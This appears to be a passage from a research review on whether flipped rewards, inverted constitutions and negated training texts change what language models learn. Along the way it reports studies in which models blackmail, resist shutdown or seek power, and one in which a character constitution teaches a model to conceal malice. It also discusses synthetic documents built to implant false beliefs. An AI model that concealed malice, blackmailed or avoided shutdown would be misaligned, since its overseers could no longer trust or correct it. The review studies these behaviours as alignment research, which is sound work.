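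Memorised benchmark problems can't explain every case, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* also reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A version of OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 20.5% on real test problems and reached 68.5% in its best run. When the prompts contained only random tokens, it never scored above 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained a mathematics problem, so the instruction must have drawn out something that training could strengthen.

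Another of its experiments tests the model-strength explanation. The researchers took one copy of OLMo-2 from the end of its main training and another after a little further training on more specialised data. They trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of answers.

| Source of the stored answers | Copy trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
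|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both copies, so it can't explain why the later copy gained more. The difference must come from the copies themselves.

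The best runs overstate the benefit of random rewards, though. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for almost all of the average gain in that row. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. An experimenter also needs correct answers to identify the best run. Random rewards can occasionally bring out a large hidden ability, but these results don't show that they reliably improve a model.

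These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so any improvement has to draw on something already in the model or the prompt. For Qwen on MATH-500, that is probably a mixture of memorised problems and useful habits. For OLMo-2, it seems to be an arithmetic ability that the model rarely uses. Clipping may explain why training strengthens these more often than it weakens them, but the evidence is mixed.

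### Better answers or better formatting?

Some apparent learning is only a change in where the model writes its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models before and after training with correct mathematics rewards. Suppose both versions correctly choose option B, but the original writes "The correct answer is B" and the trained one puts B in a box. A scoring program that reads only the box marks only the trained model correct.

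Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts both forms. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Formatting accounted for 82% of the original gain, or 77% when language models read the answers instead. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, formatting accounted for almost none of the gain.

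The same explanation doesn't directly apply to MATH-500, where 96 to 97% of outputs with a readable answer had it in a box both before and after training, and the formatting gain was close to zero. But the prompt format can lower a model's starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with its official chat template than without it. Much of its gain from training only brought it back to the score the untrained model got without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of *Spurious Rewards* and several other papers after comparing the papers' reported scores with official or standardised ones.

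In a sign-flip test, correct-answer and wrong-answer rewards are both given only for readable answers. If the model starts out formatting its answers badly, training on either reward can raise its score by fixing the formatting. A truly negated reward would encourage bad formatting, because an unreadable answer counts as a failure and earns 1.

Accurate and false rewards can also both help without any training. *TR-ICRL* (2026) put messages about rewards in the prompt while Qwen2.5-7B revised its answers. Accurate messages worked best, but false ones still worked better than none. The paper's explanation is that a model tends to keep an answer it has high confidence in, whatever the message says, while a message saying the answer is wrong can lead it to revise a bad one. This method never changes the model's weights, so clipping can't have caused the improvement.

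### When the recorded sign is wrong

Real rewards are often partly inverted because graders make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* summarises their effect with one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that don't. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a coin flip has 0, and a fully negated reward has −1. If errors are random, theory predicts that the model improves when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments with code-writing models match this prediction.

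Models can learn from a bad grader as long as J stays above zero. One study in the survey reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the rewards reversed, it learned nothing. This suggests that the model was following the correct majority of rewards, rather than improving whether or not they were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, although J was still 0.4.

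Reversing a label can therefore correct it. In an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based graders had rejected, 38.5% were correct. The graders had usually rejected these because they were in an unexpected format, notation or language. Fixing these mistakes raised the trained model's final score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

Flipping preference labels also improved training in RLTHF, a method that combines labels from AI models with limited human checking. The flipped labels were the ones that contradicted a reward model's predictions. If they had all been right, flipping them should have made training worse, so some of them were probably wrong. A reward model can be used to find such errors because it learns the pattern in most of the labels, and its predictions then differ from the labels that don't fit. Part of the benefit could also come from no longer training on confusing pairs with their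 original labels. Removing those pairs instead of flipping them would help separate the two explanations.

Inverting a dataset for a sign-flip test also inverts its mistakes. If 20% of the preference labels are wrong, the original labels match the intended preference in 80% of pairs and its opposite in 20%. In the flipped data, these proportions are reversed. Comparing the two therefore understates the effect of flipping accurate labels.

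### From mathematics to safety

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and much of it comes from one model family. *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies but mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, which are common in safety training. The 2019 bug is closer to a safety test, because its reward came from human judgements about acceptable text. OpenAI's work on persona features is also closer, as it compared graders that rewarded correct answers with graders that rewarded incorrect ones and looked for misbehaviour beyond the training task.

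The results in mathematics still suggest what could go wrong with a safety reward. If random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, they could make a cautious model refuse more often, which would raise its safety score, while the same rewards might make a reckless model worse. In the cautious model, a random reward would look like successful safety training even though it contained no information about safety.

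Negating a safety reward could also have no effect in a short run because the model never produces the behaviour that the negated reward favours. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so if every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and writes 16 answers to it. There is an 85% chance that all 16 are refusals, in which case the model learns nothing from that group, whether the reward favours refusing or complying.

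## Do the words of a constitution matter?

Developers can use a constitution in at least three ways. They can put it in the prompt of a judge model that chooses between answers, have a model rewrite answers to fit it and train on the results, or train a model on documents that discuss it. The words influence a judge most directly, and researchers have come closest to inverting a constitution in that setting.

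### A constitution from reversed labels

Constitutional training starts with written principles and uses them to produce labelled data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead derives principles from data that is already labelled. GPT-4o was given pairs of answers that people had ranked and proposed principles that would explain their choices, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm merged near-duplicates, tested how well each principle predicted the labels, and kept the best five. A judge model then used those five principles to label 65 new pairs.

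They also swapped every human label, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and derived new constitutions from the swapped data. GPT-4o agreed with the swapped labels 26.9% of the time without a constitution and 66.4% with one of these constitutions. The table converts these results to agreement with the *original* labels so that the two kinds of constitution can be compared.

| Judge | No constitution | Constitution from original labels | Constitution from swapped labels | Content-dependent part | Shared part |
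|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 68.5 | 33.6 | +17.4 | −21.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.5 | 67.4 | 60.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 |

GPT-4o's large shared part is mostly a ceiling effect. It already agreed with the human labels, so a constitution derived from them could change few of its choices, while one derived from the swapped labels could change many. The content clearly affected GPT-4o's choices but hardly affected GPT-3.5's, although both judges read the same constitutions, written by GPT-4o. An experimenter who tested only GPT-3.5 might therefore have concluded that the words have no effect. GPT-3.5 could follow inverted principles in an easier test, with 30 pairs built around truthfulness, helpfulness and politeness. Its agreement with the swapped labels rose from 0 to 84%, though it was labelling the same pairs that the principles came from.

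It is less clear *which* words mattered. With no constitution, GPT-4o would have matched the swapped labels 72.3% of the time by picking the answer it normally rejects. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles that oppose the model's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", leading the model to make opposite choices even where none of the principles applies. If so, the constitution's overall direction affected the results more than its individual principles did. However, when the researchers skipped the testing step and used a random sample of the candidate principles, agreement with the swapped labels was only 40.8%.

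### What the judge adds

Clifford and colleagues, including Findeis, measured how much of the decision comes from the judge rather than the principles. They gave the same principles to two procedures. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model voted on each pair under each principle separately, and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

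The language model matched the human choice 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. It probably helps that the model can apply its own standard for a good answer when principles are vague or conflict. Replacing weak principles and rewriting marginal ones closed most of the gap and raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%.

Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they favoured the same one about 72% of the time. When a single model was asked repeatedly, it favoured the same one about 81% of the time, so randomness explains only some of the disagreement between models.

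The judge's default preferences can make a constitution look less important than it is. Suppose the constitution settles 40 of 100 comparisons and the judge's default preferences settle the other 60. Inverting the constitution changes only 40 labels. A model trained on either set of labels will learn the judge's preferences from the other 60, and this will appear as a shared effect in a sign-flip test. The same inversion would change more labels if the constitution were clearer or the judge followed it more closely.

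### Different principles, similar refusals

The next question is whether a difference in wording affects the trained model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on principles from a public consultation with one trained on principles from Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias across nine dimensions, and the two did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is some evidence that the choice of principles has an effect, but it was not a sign-flip test, because the two sets of principles were not opposites.

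Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, used constitutions that disagree more. They wrote one about duties (deontology), one about outcomes (consequentialism), one about virtues, and one for a subordinate agent that defers to humans. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training and gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time on a benchmark of harmful requests. A larger model criticised and rewrote Mistral's answers under each constitution. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Mistral on each set of rewritten answers, using the same requests and the same number of examples each time.

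All four constitutions made the model much safer, even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The least effective of these narrow versions still cut harmful answers by about 56 percentage points on a benchmark that also covers weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. The virtue constitution did best after broad training and the subordinate one worst, but these differences in safety were small compared with the improvement that all four produced.

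A second test did separate them. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements, for example that they have a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training had the opposite effect. The results for the other two constitutions are harder to interpret because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics, and the subordinate model hedged so much after broad training that it rarely agreed or disagreed with anything.

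So the training's effect on moral beliefs depended on the constitution, but its effect on harmful answers mostly didn't. This doesn't make the safety improvement a placebo effect, because moral content that the constitutions share could explain it. For example, one of the requests asks whether morning or night is a better time to steal from a convenience store, and Kant, Bentham and Aristotle would all disapprove of the theft. Comparing the constitutions with each other can't show whether moral content is necessary for the improvement. That would take a constitution with no moral content, or one under which the larger model leaves harmful answers as they are.

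### Eleven characters and a common benefit

*Context Awareness*, the character-training study that helped to inspire the placebo view, did include a constitution that favours harm. The study's eleven characters came from a public pipeline by Maiya and colleagues (2025), which has two stages, according to *a list of research directions in character training*. In the first, a stronger model with the constitution in its prompt supplies answers, and a smaller model learns to imitate them through DPO. In the second, the smaller model trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on conversations about it between two copies of itself.

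For the harmful fine-tuning in the main comparison, the team used three datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They left out a fourth, of insecure code, because it produced almost no broad misbehaviour in any model. After each round of harmful training, the model answered eight general questions 50 times each. One asked what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the team counted scores of 30 or below as critically misaligned.

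In Qwen 2.5 7B, all eleven characters gave critically misaligned answers less often (4.4 to 6.0%) than the model with no character training (7.0%). The table shows the characters with the lowest and highest rates, along with three constitutions that the team wrote later to resist harmful training. "Metacommunication" means noticing what kind of message one is dealing with, such as a role-play or sincere advice.

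| Constitution | Critically misaligned answers | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 1,200 |
| Humour | 4.4% | 1,200 |
| Misalignment | 6.0% | 1,200 |
| Goodness and metacommunication, best version | 3.8% | about 240 |
| Goodness and metacommunication, fullest version | 5.0% | about 240 |
| Metacommunication only | 7.9% | about 240 |

The average alignment scores were even closer together. All eleven characters, including misalignment, averaged between 84.6 and 85.8, about 5 points above the model with no character training. Sycophancy averaged 85.2 and sarcasm 85.4.

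The goodness and misalignment characters are the closest to a constitution and its inverse. Since every character's critical rate was between 4.4 and 6.0%, the part of the effect that depends on content can be at most 0.8 percentage points for this pair, while the shared part is a reduction of 1.0 to 1.8 points. If these figures are taken at face value, most of the protection came from something the two characters share.

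The critical rates are less solid than they look, though. The misalignment character produced 72 critically misaligned answers, compared with 84 from the untreated model. If the answers were independent, that gap would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The humour character, with about 53, is stronger evidence of a protective effect. But all eleven comparisons use the same untreated model, so if harmful training happened to make that model unusually misaligned, every character would look protective.

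The results from the later constitutions are evidence against the idea that the pipeline protects a model whatever the constitution says. The model trained with the same pipeline on a constitution about metacommunication alone had a higher critical rate than the untreated model. Because there were so few answers, that rate is uncertain by more than 3 percentage points in either direction, so the constitution may have helped a little or not at all. A commenter pointed out that the best version's 3.8% is just as uncertain.

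Even within the original eleven, the effect of the content seems to depend on the harmful data. After training on extreme sports, the mathematical character gave critically misaligned answers 0.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the untreated model. After training on risky financial advice, it gave them 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the untreated model. The team suggests that mathematical training overlaps with finance, but with 400 answers per dataset, the financial difference is about three answers, which is too small to need an explanation.

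The clearest evidence that the words matter comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Most characters protected this model too, and the sycophantic one averaged 91.2 for alignment, compared with 85.0 for the untreated model, but the sarcastic one averaged only 65.9. These two constitutions went through the same pipeline, yet their scores were 25 points apart, on opposite sides of the baseline. In its worst answers, the sarcastic Llama model repeated stock sneers that often began "Oh yes" or "Ah yes", whereas the sarcastic Qwen model's worst answers were often not sarcastic.

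A commenter found the sarcasm result unsurprising because OpenAI's work on persona features had found that training on bad advice strengthens internal features related to sarcasm, especially when the advice is blatantly bad. Such advice may be closer to what a sarcastic character would say anyway. The commenter predicted that the sarcastic character would be more vulnerable to blatantly bad advice, and the covertly malicious one to subtly bad advice. If so, the difference would be hard to explain by the pipeline alone.

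### Did the malicious character take hold?

The argument that a constitution's content doesn't matter depends mainly on the model with the misalignment character. Before any harmful fine-tuning, that model scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment on 80 answers. Either the constitution had not made it malicious, or the test couldn't detect the malice. Either way, its good score after harmful training is weak evidence that a malicious constitution protects as well as a benevolent one.

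The second possibility seems likelier, because the training did change the model. The team cites figures from Maiya and colleagues showing that training Qwen on this character lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 54.7% to 35.6%. It also made the model more inclined to argue. *Side Effects of Character Training* scored a set of character-trained models on every constitution in the set and found that most had acquired the one they were trained on, so it would be unusual for the training to fail completely. However, another commenter reported that a single question is normally more than enough to bring out misalignment in models like this, and asked whether the team had read the answers.

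The constitution's instruction to hide malice would explain the high score. A model that had learned to hide malice might keep giving helpful-looking answers to general questions even after training on crudely harmful advice. Its low rate of openly misaligned answers would then result from the constitution's content, which included concealment among the traits it taught. A constitution for an *openly* malicious character would be a better inverse. A model trained on it should score badly before the harmful training, and the experimenters could then see whether the harmful training made it worse.

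The team's measurements inside the model don't settle this either. Harmful training moved the goodness character's activations less far along a "misalignment direction" than the untreated model's. The team reports this comparison only for the goodness character, so it doesn't show whether a malicious character's activations would also move less. The pipeline also never produced a misalignment character for Llama, so the argument from the malicious constitution depends on one 7-billion-parameter model.

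### A constitution with nothing in it

The team planned two controls, a constitution with empty traits and ordinary fine-tuning with no constitution, but doesn't seem to have published results from them, so the main question about this study is still open. Birardi, writing for the team, explained that each empty trait would come with varied everyday prompts, so the model would still practise one principle in many situations.

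Even a bland constitution has some content. "I read what the user writes before responding" comes close to describing conscientiousness, which might help a model resist bad training. The teacher that writes the example answers is another source of values, since a well-behaved teacher will probably give well-behaved answers even under a constitution that never mentions behaviour. If the neutral constitution protected the model, the experimenters would still need to check the example answers written under it before concluding that values had no effect.

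### Adding a constitution to the training text

Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents, after most of a model's general training and before it learns to act as an assistant. One team midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3-Super, on synthetic documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution. The full corpus had 394 million tokens, mixed evenly with ordinary text. The control model received only ordinary text.

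In a test where a model can blackmail someone, the constitutional models did so less often than the control, by 18.5 percentage points straight after midtraining. The gap persisted through later training, at 18.7 points after instruction training and 17.5 after further training on unrelated mathematics problems. The team found no loss in the model's abilities. The constitutional models were also better at first at resisting pressure over two turns of conversation and at resolving conflicts between values, but these advantages disappeared after instruction training.

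The team varied the order of the documents and whether they included explicit reasoning. Neither made much lasting difference, and the team concluded that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure. The experiment supports the claim about structure better than the claim about content, because the team trained no model on an opposite constitution or on synthetic documents about something harmless. The constitutional models differed from the control in their values, but they had also been trained on a lot of text about AI systems, all of it written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any of these differences could have reduced blackmail. A matched set of documents about careful cooking and gardening, like the neutral corpus in *Constitutional adapters*, would have helped to separate their effects.

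OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to a sign-flip test, because it compares documents about aligned AI with documents about misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agentic work, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores. This is evidence against the idea that the content of such documents decides how a finished model behaves, although it comes from one model and one kind of document. It also makes it more important that the blackmail experiment didn't test documents with the opposite values, since we can't assume they would have increased blackmail.

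### The same demonstrations after different documents

Two other experiments better isolate the effect of the documents. They give models different documents, then train them on identical examples of behaviour, so the examples can't explain any difference in the results.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same examples of these cheese preferences. The first went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The results held over four training runs. The documents had less effect without the cheese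 examples, so the examples seem to have activated an explanation that the model had already been trained on.

Affordability and patriotism aren't opposites, and a model could easily hold both values. Li and colleagues therefore showed that different documents have different effects, but they didn't show that reversing a document's content reverses its effect.

They also tested wording more directly, using three specifications with the same five rules about safe behaviour. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third split them into many subrules, making it about as long as the version with reasons. Both longer versions produced better behaviour than the bare rules. The researchers also counted how often models twisted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B,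 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Since the two longer versions were about the same length, the difference between them is evidence that reasons have an effect beyond that of extra text.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison, set in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, with rules such as giving work to the crew with the fewest runs this year. Another described clerks who maximise profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew. A control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest.

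The researchers then tested the models on assignments where the two policies led to different crews. The large model GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. The content-dependent part, measured as the rate of charter choices, is at least 41 percentage points. In this set-up, the content of the documents almost completely determined what the model learned from identical examples.

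Baines and colleagues undid this by replacing just 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposing policy. The charter model's charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. The profit model kept more of its original policy, perhaps because models already associate business decisions with saving money. An experimenter who ran only the version with these replacements might have concluded that the documents had no influence, when stronger evidence about what the task required had outweighed them.

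The charter model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often after contamination as without it. A manipulation check consisting only of questions about the model's principles would therefore have passed, even though those principles had little effect on how it assigned crews.

The effect also depended on the training method. In a version of Gemma 4, reading about the charter raised charter choices by 34 points over the control when the model learned from example assignments, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

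Baines and colleagues also asked how much of the effect came from the stated rules and how much from worked examples in the documents. They trained models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested compliance with the other two. In GLM-4.5-Air, 19% of choices complied without documents about the charter and 53% with them. In Gemma 3 27B, the increase was smaller, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank in both models when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses with the same amount of general description. Some of the apparent influence of a constitution's principles may therefore be imitation of the examples that come with them.

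These experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and the shipping world is much simpler than the situations a real constitution covers.

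## Does negating or reversing a text reverse what a model learns from it?

Few of the experiments with constitutions and training documents include a true inverse, partly because text is hard to invert. Negating a vector flips the sign of every number in it, but adding "not" to a text leaves nearly all of it unchanged. "Do not deceive" still contains the word "deceive", and a 500-word story about deception is still mostly about deception after someone adds a 20-word warning at the top.

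The formula for training on documents shows why this matters. The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, by lowering

loss = −Σ log p(word | earlier words)

Each word in a text adds a term to the training objective, and training makes that word more likely in its context. A warning that a claim is false adds its own terms and changes the context of later words, but it doesn't reverse the sign of any other term, so the model is still trained to write the false claim.

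There are several ways to invert the sentence "Marta stole the money".

| Kind of inverse | Example | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Warning outside the claim | "The next sentence is false. Marta stole the money." | The original claim, after a warning |
| Negation inside the claim | "Marta did not steal the money." | A denial |
| Opposite content | "Marta found the money and returned it." | A different story |

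When the warning is outside the sentence, a model can fit the text either by absorbing the claim as a fact or by learning that such claims follow such warnings. Both predict the training text equally well, but only the second leaves the model's beliefs unchanged. A "not" inside the sentence should be harder to ignore, because the model can't predict the sentence correctly without it. Using opposite content avoids this problem but creates another, because two different stories differ in more than their moral.

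### Learning the claim and not the warning

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) trained a model on documents about fabricated claims, with warnings that the claims were false. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. If we treat the two sets of documents as an intervention and its inverse, the shared effect is the average rise, 88 percentage points, and the content-dependent effect is half the difference between the rises, 1.9 points.

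Belief could fall by at most 2.5 points, so a floor effect hides some of the effect a successful negation could have. But it can't explain a rise of 86 points. In log-odds, the warnings removed only about 7% of the increase.

The model did understand the warnings. It recognised the claims as false when the same documents were in its prompt. An experimenter who checked the inverse by showing the model a document and asking whether the claim was true would conclude that the negation worked.

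An earlier experiment tested more specific corrections. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. Some claims were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and others were merely wrong, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. In one version, every document began with a notice saying the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

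Both notices weakened belief in the absurd facts, which the model already had strong reasons to reject, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. The model easily identified the notices when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

Slocum and colleagues did stop the model from learning the false facts when they trained it on conversations with a system prompt instead of on documents. The system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the false facts. The same instruction worked less well in documents.

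Their explanation is that the model learns the answers as part of a role, which leaves its ordinary truthful behaviour unchanged. Another possibility is that the model could read the required answers from the system prompt, which contained the false facts, and so had little need to store them in its weights. A conversation with the same summary but no instruction to pretend would help to distinguish between these explanations.

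#### Warnings about behaviour

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether warnings prevent a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, from learning to write code with security flaws. Enkhbayar mixed each kind of training material with clean code, then asked the model for programs that could plausibly contain the flaws.

| Training material | Outputs with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
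| Vulnerable code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as hacking in fiction | 23.3% |
| Explicitly secure code | 10.0% |

The warned code is a negated version of the original vulnerable code, and the secure code is close to the opposite of the original. In a sign-flip test, comparing the vulnerable code with the warned code gives a content-dependent part of 3.3 percentage points, while comparing it with the secure code gives 36.7. An experimenter who used only the warned code would conclude that the model learns to write vulnerable programs whatever the training material recommends.

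The sample was probably only 30 outputs per condition, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/30. If so, the apparent benefits of the warning and of secure code over no training are each a difference of two outputs. The large gap between warned and secure code is much safer to rely on.

All the outputs from the model trained on warned code included the warning format. The model had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then the code it was supposed to avoid. Enkhbayar argues that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there. In these documents, the warning predicts vulnerable code, so the association the model learned is accurate.

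Enkhbayar's evidence from inside a model is weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, features linked to code execution were about equally active whether or not the vulnerable code came with a warning, and much less active for secure code. A feature that responds to vulnerable code should be active with or without the warning, so the similar activity does little to support the claim that the model doesn't distinguish describing a flaw from committing one.

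### Models can also misread "not"

In *Negation Neglect*, the model interpreted the denial correctly but still learned the denied claim. In other cases, the model misreads the denial. If a judge misreads a negated principle in a constitution, the training labels it produces will not be the inverse of the originals.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer. Across eight models, the original answer was repeated in 37 to 71% of cases, including about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models may sometimes have read the question charitably, since a person might also take such an odd question for a typing error, but the rates are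 still high enough to matter.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models handle negation. Some attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly, while other parts of the model promote a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. If the suppression is too weak, the model still answers Madrid. Negation may therefore have the least effect on the content a model is most confident about.

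In Gemma 3 12B, "not" also changed the activations at the end of the prompt in much the same direction across different questions. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction seems to represent a general instruction to look for another answer.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B can suppress the negated idea, but more often build a representation of the whole negative phrase. "Not gas", for example, promotes liquids and solids. Wrong answers came largely from attention in late layers that favoured simple shortcuts and overrode correctly processed negation. Removing that attention greatly improved accuracy.

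Whether a model treats a negated sentence as the opposite of the original can also depend on the stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements about geography. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, before post-training, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But OLMo 2 barely used this information in its answers, and Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Post-training fixed the problem, which the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did not have.

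When models can only answer yes or no, it can be hard to tell whether they misread a negation. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed questionable actions 29% of the time when asked whether someone "should" act, and 80% of the time when the wording was "should NOT". Disagreeing with "They should NOT rob the store" counted as endorsing the robbery. The paper attributes the increase to models ignoring "NOT", but a habit of disagreeing with everything would produce almost the same result. If the models could only agree or disagree, they disagreed with the first wording 71% of the time and the second 80%.

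### Stories about good and bad AI

Opposite stories avoid the problem of negation because they can describe opposite behavior without using "not". In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about AI systems affect how a model behaves when told that it is an AI system. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model received only ordinary text. For two others, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents about AI systems, which chose aligned actions in one model's documents and misaligned actions in the other's.

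The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had based the documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back another 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Scenarios | No added stories | Misaligned AI stories | Aligned AI stories |
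|---|---|---|---|
| Used to write the stories | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Held back | 40% | 40% | 6% |

On the first set of scenarios, the aligned stories' effect consists of −21 points that depend on content and −15 points shared with the misaligned stories. On the held-back scenarios, only the aligned stories had any effect. A floor or ceiling can't explain the aligned stories' larger effect, because the starting rates left plenty of room in both directions. On the first set, the aligned stories lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 2.1, while the misaligned stories raised them by only 0.2.

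#### How well matched were the stories?

The misaligned and aligned document sets were well matched by simple measures. They covered the same scenarios in the same genres, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up the same share of training. Scenarios had an average of 2,780 misaligned documents and 2,815 aligned ones.

The model's starting point was less balanced, because its ordinary training text already contained a great deal about dangerous AI. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% on the first set and from 40% to 22% on the second. The unfiltered model had therefore already learned something from stories like the misaligned ones, so adding more may have had little effect. This gives some direct support to the asymmetry view as applied to training documents.

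The characters could also differ in how closely they resemble the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an AI assistant absorbs traits more readily from characters who are like it, even when the characters are human. A polite AI that reports a fault may resemble an assistant more than a scheming one does, so equal numbers of stories about each may not have equal influence. But *Story Imprinting* tested models that were already assistants, while Tice and colleagues measured the effects in the table before their models were.

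The aligned stories also contain plenty of misalignment, since they often describe an AI that considers the harmful option, sees its appeal and rejects it. If models learned whatever a text mentions, these stories should have taught the harmful option too. They may differ from a document with a warning label because the rejection is one of the character's actions, so the model has to predict it to continue the story, whereas the text below a label can be the same whether the label is true or false.

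A score of 51% after training on the misaligned stories is no sign of a preference for misaligned actions, since guessing between two options gives 50%. Thousands of documents about each scenario had not taught the model to make the choices their AI characters made. The same kind of documents had a larger effect when the researchers added them near the end of training, so the weak result is partly due to timing.

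After post-training, even the misaligned stories appeared to help. The model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without added stories, though more than the one trained on aligned stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. They trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

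OpenAI's midtraining comparison used 230,000 stories from each of these same two sets, on a model about the size of o4-mini. The aligned and misaligned stories led to similar scores on realistic tests. On every chat test, models trained on either set scored at least as high on alignment as a model trained without the stories. On a benchmark that tests concern for human well-being, the misaligned stories led to higher scores than the aligned ones.

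OpenAI suggests that the documents might help by making alignment more salient to the model, whichever side their characters take. The benefit would then come from the stories' subject rather than their moral. The experiment can't establish this because it had no neutral control. The comparison model skipped this 340-million-token stage of training.

### Prompts with the opposite meaning

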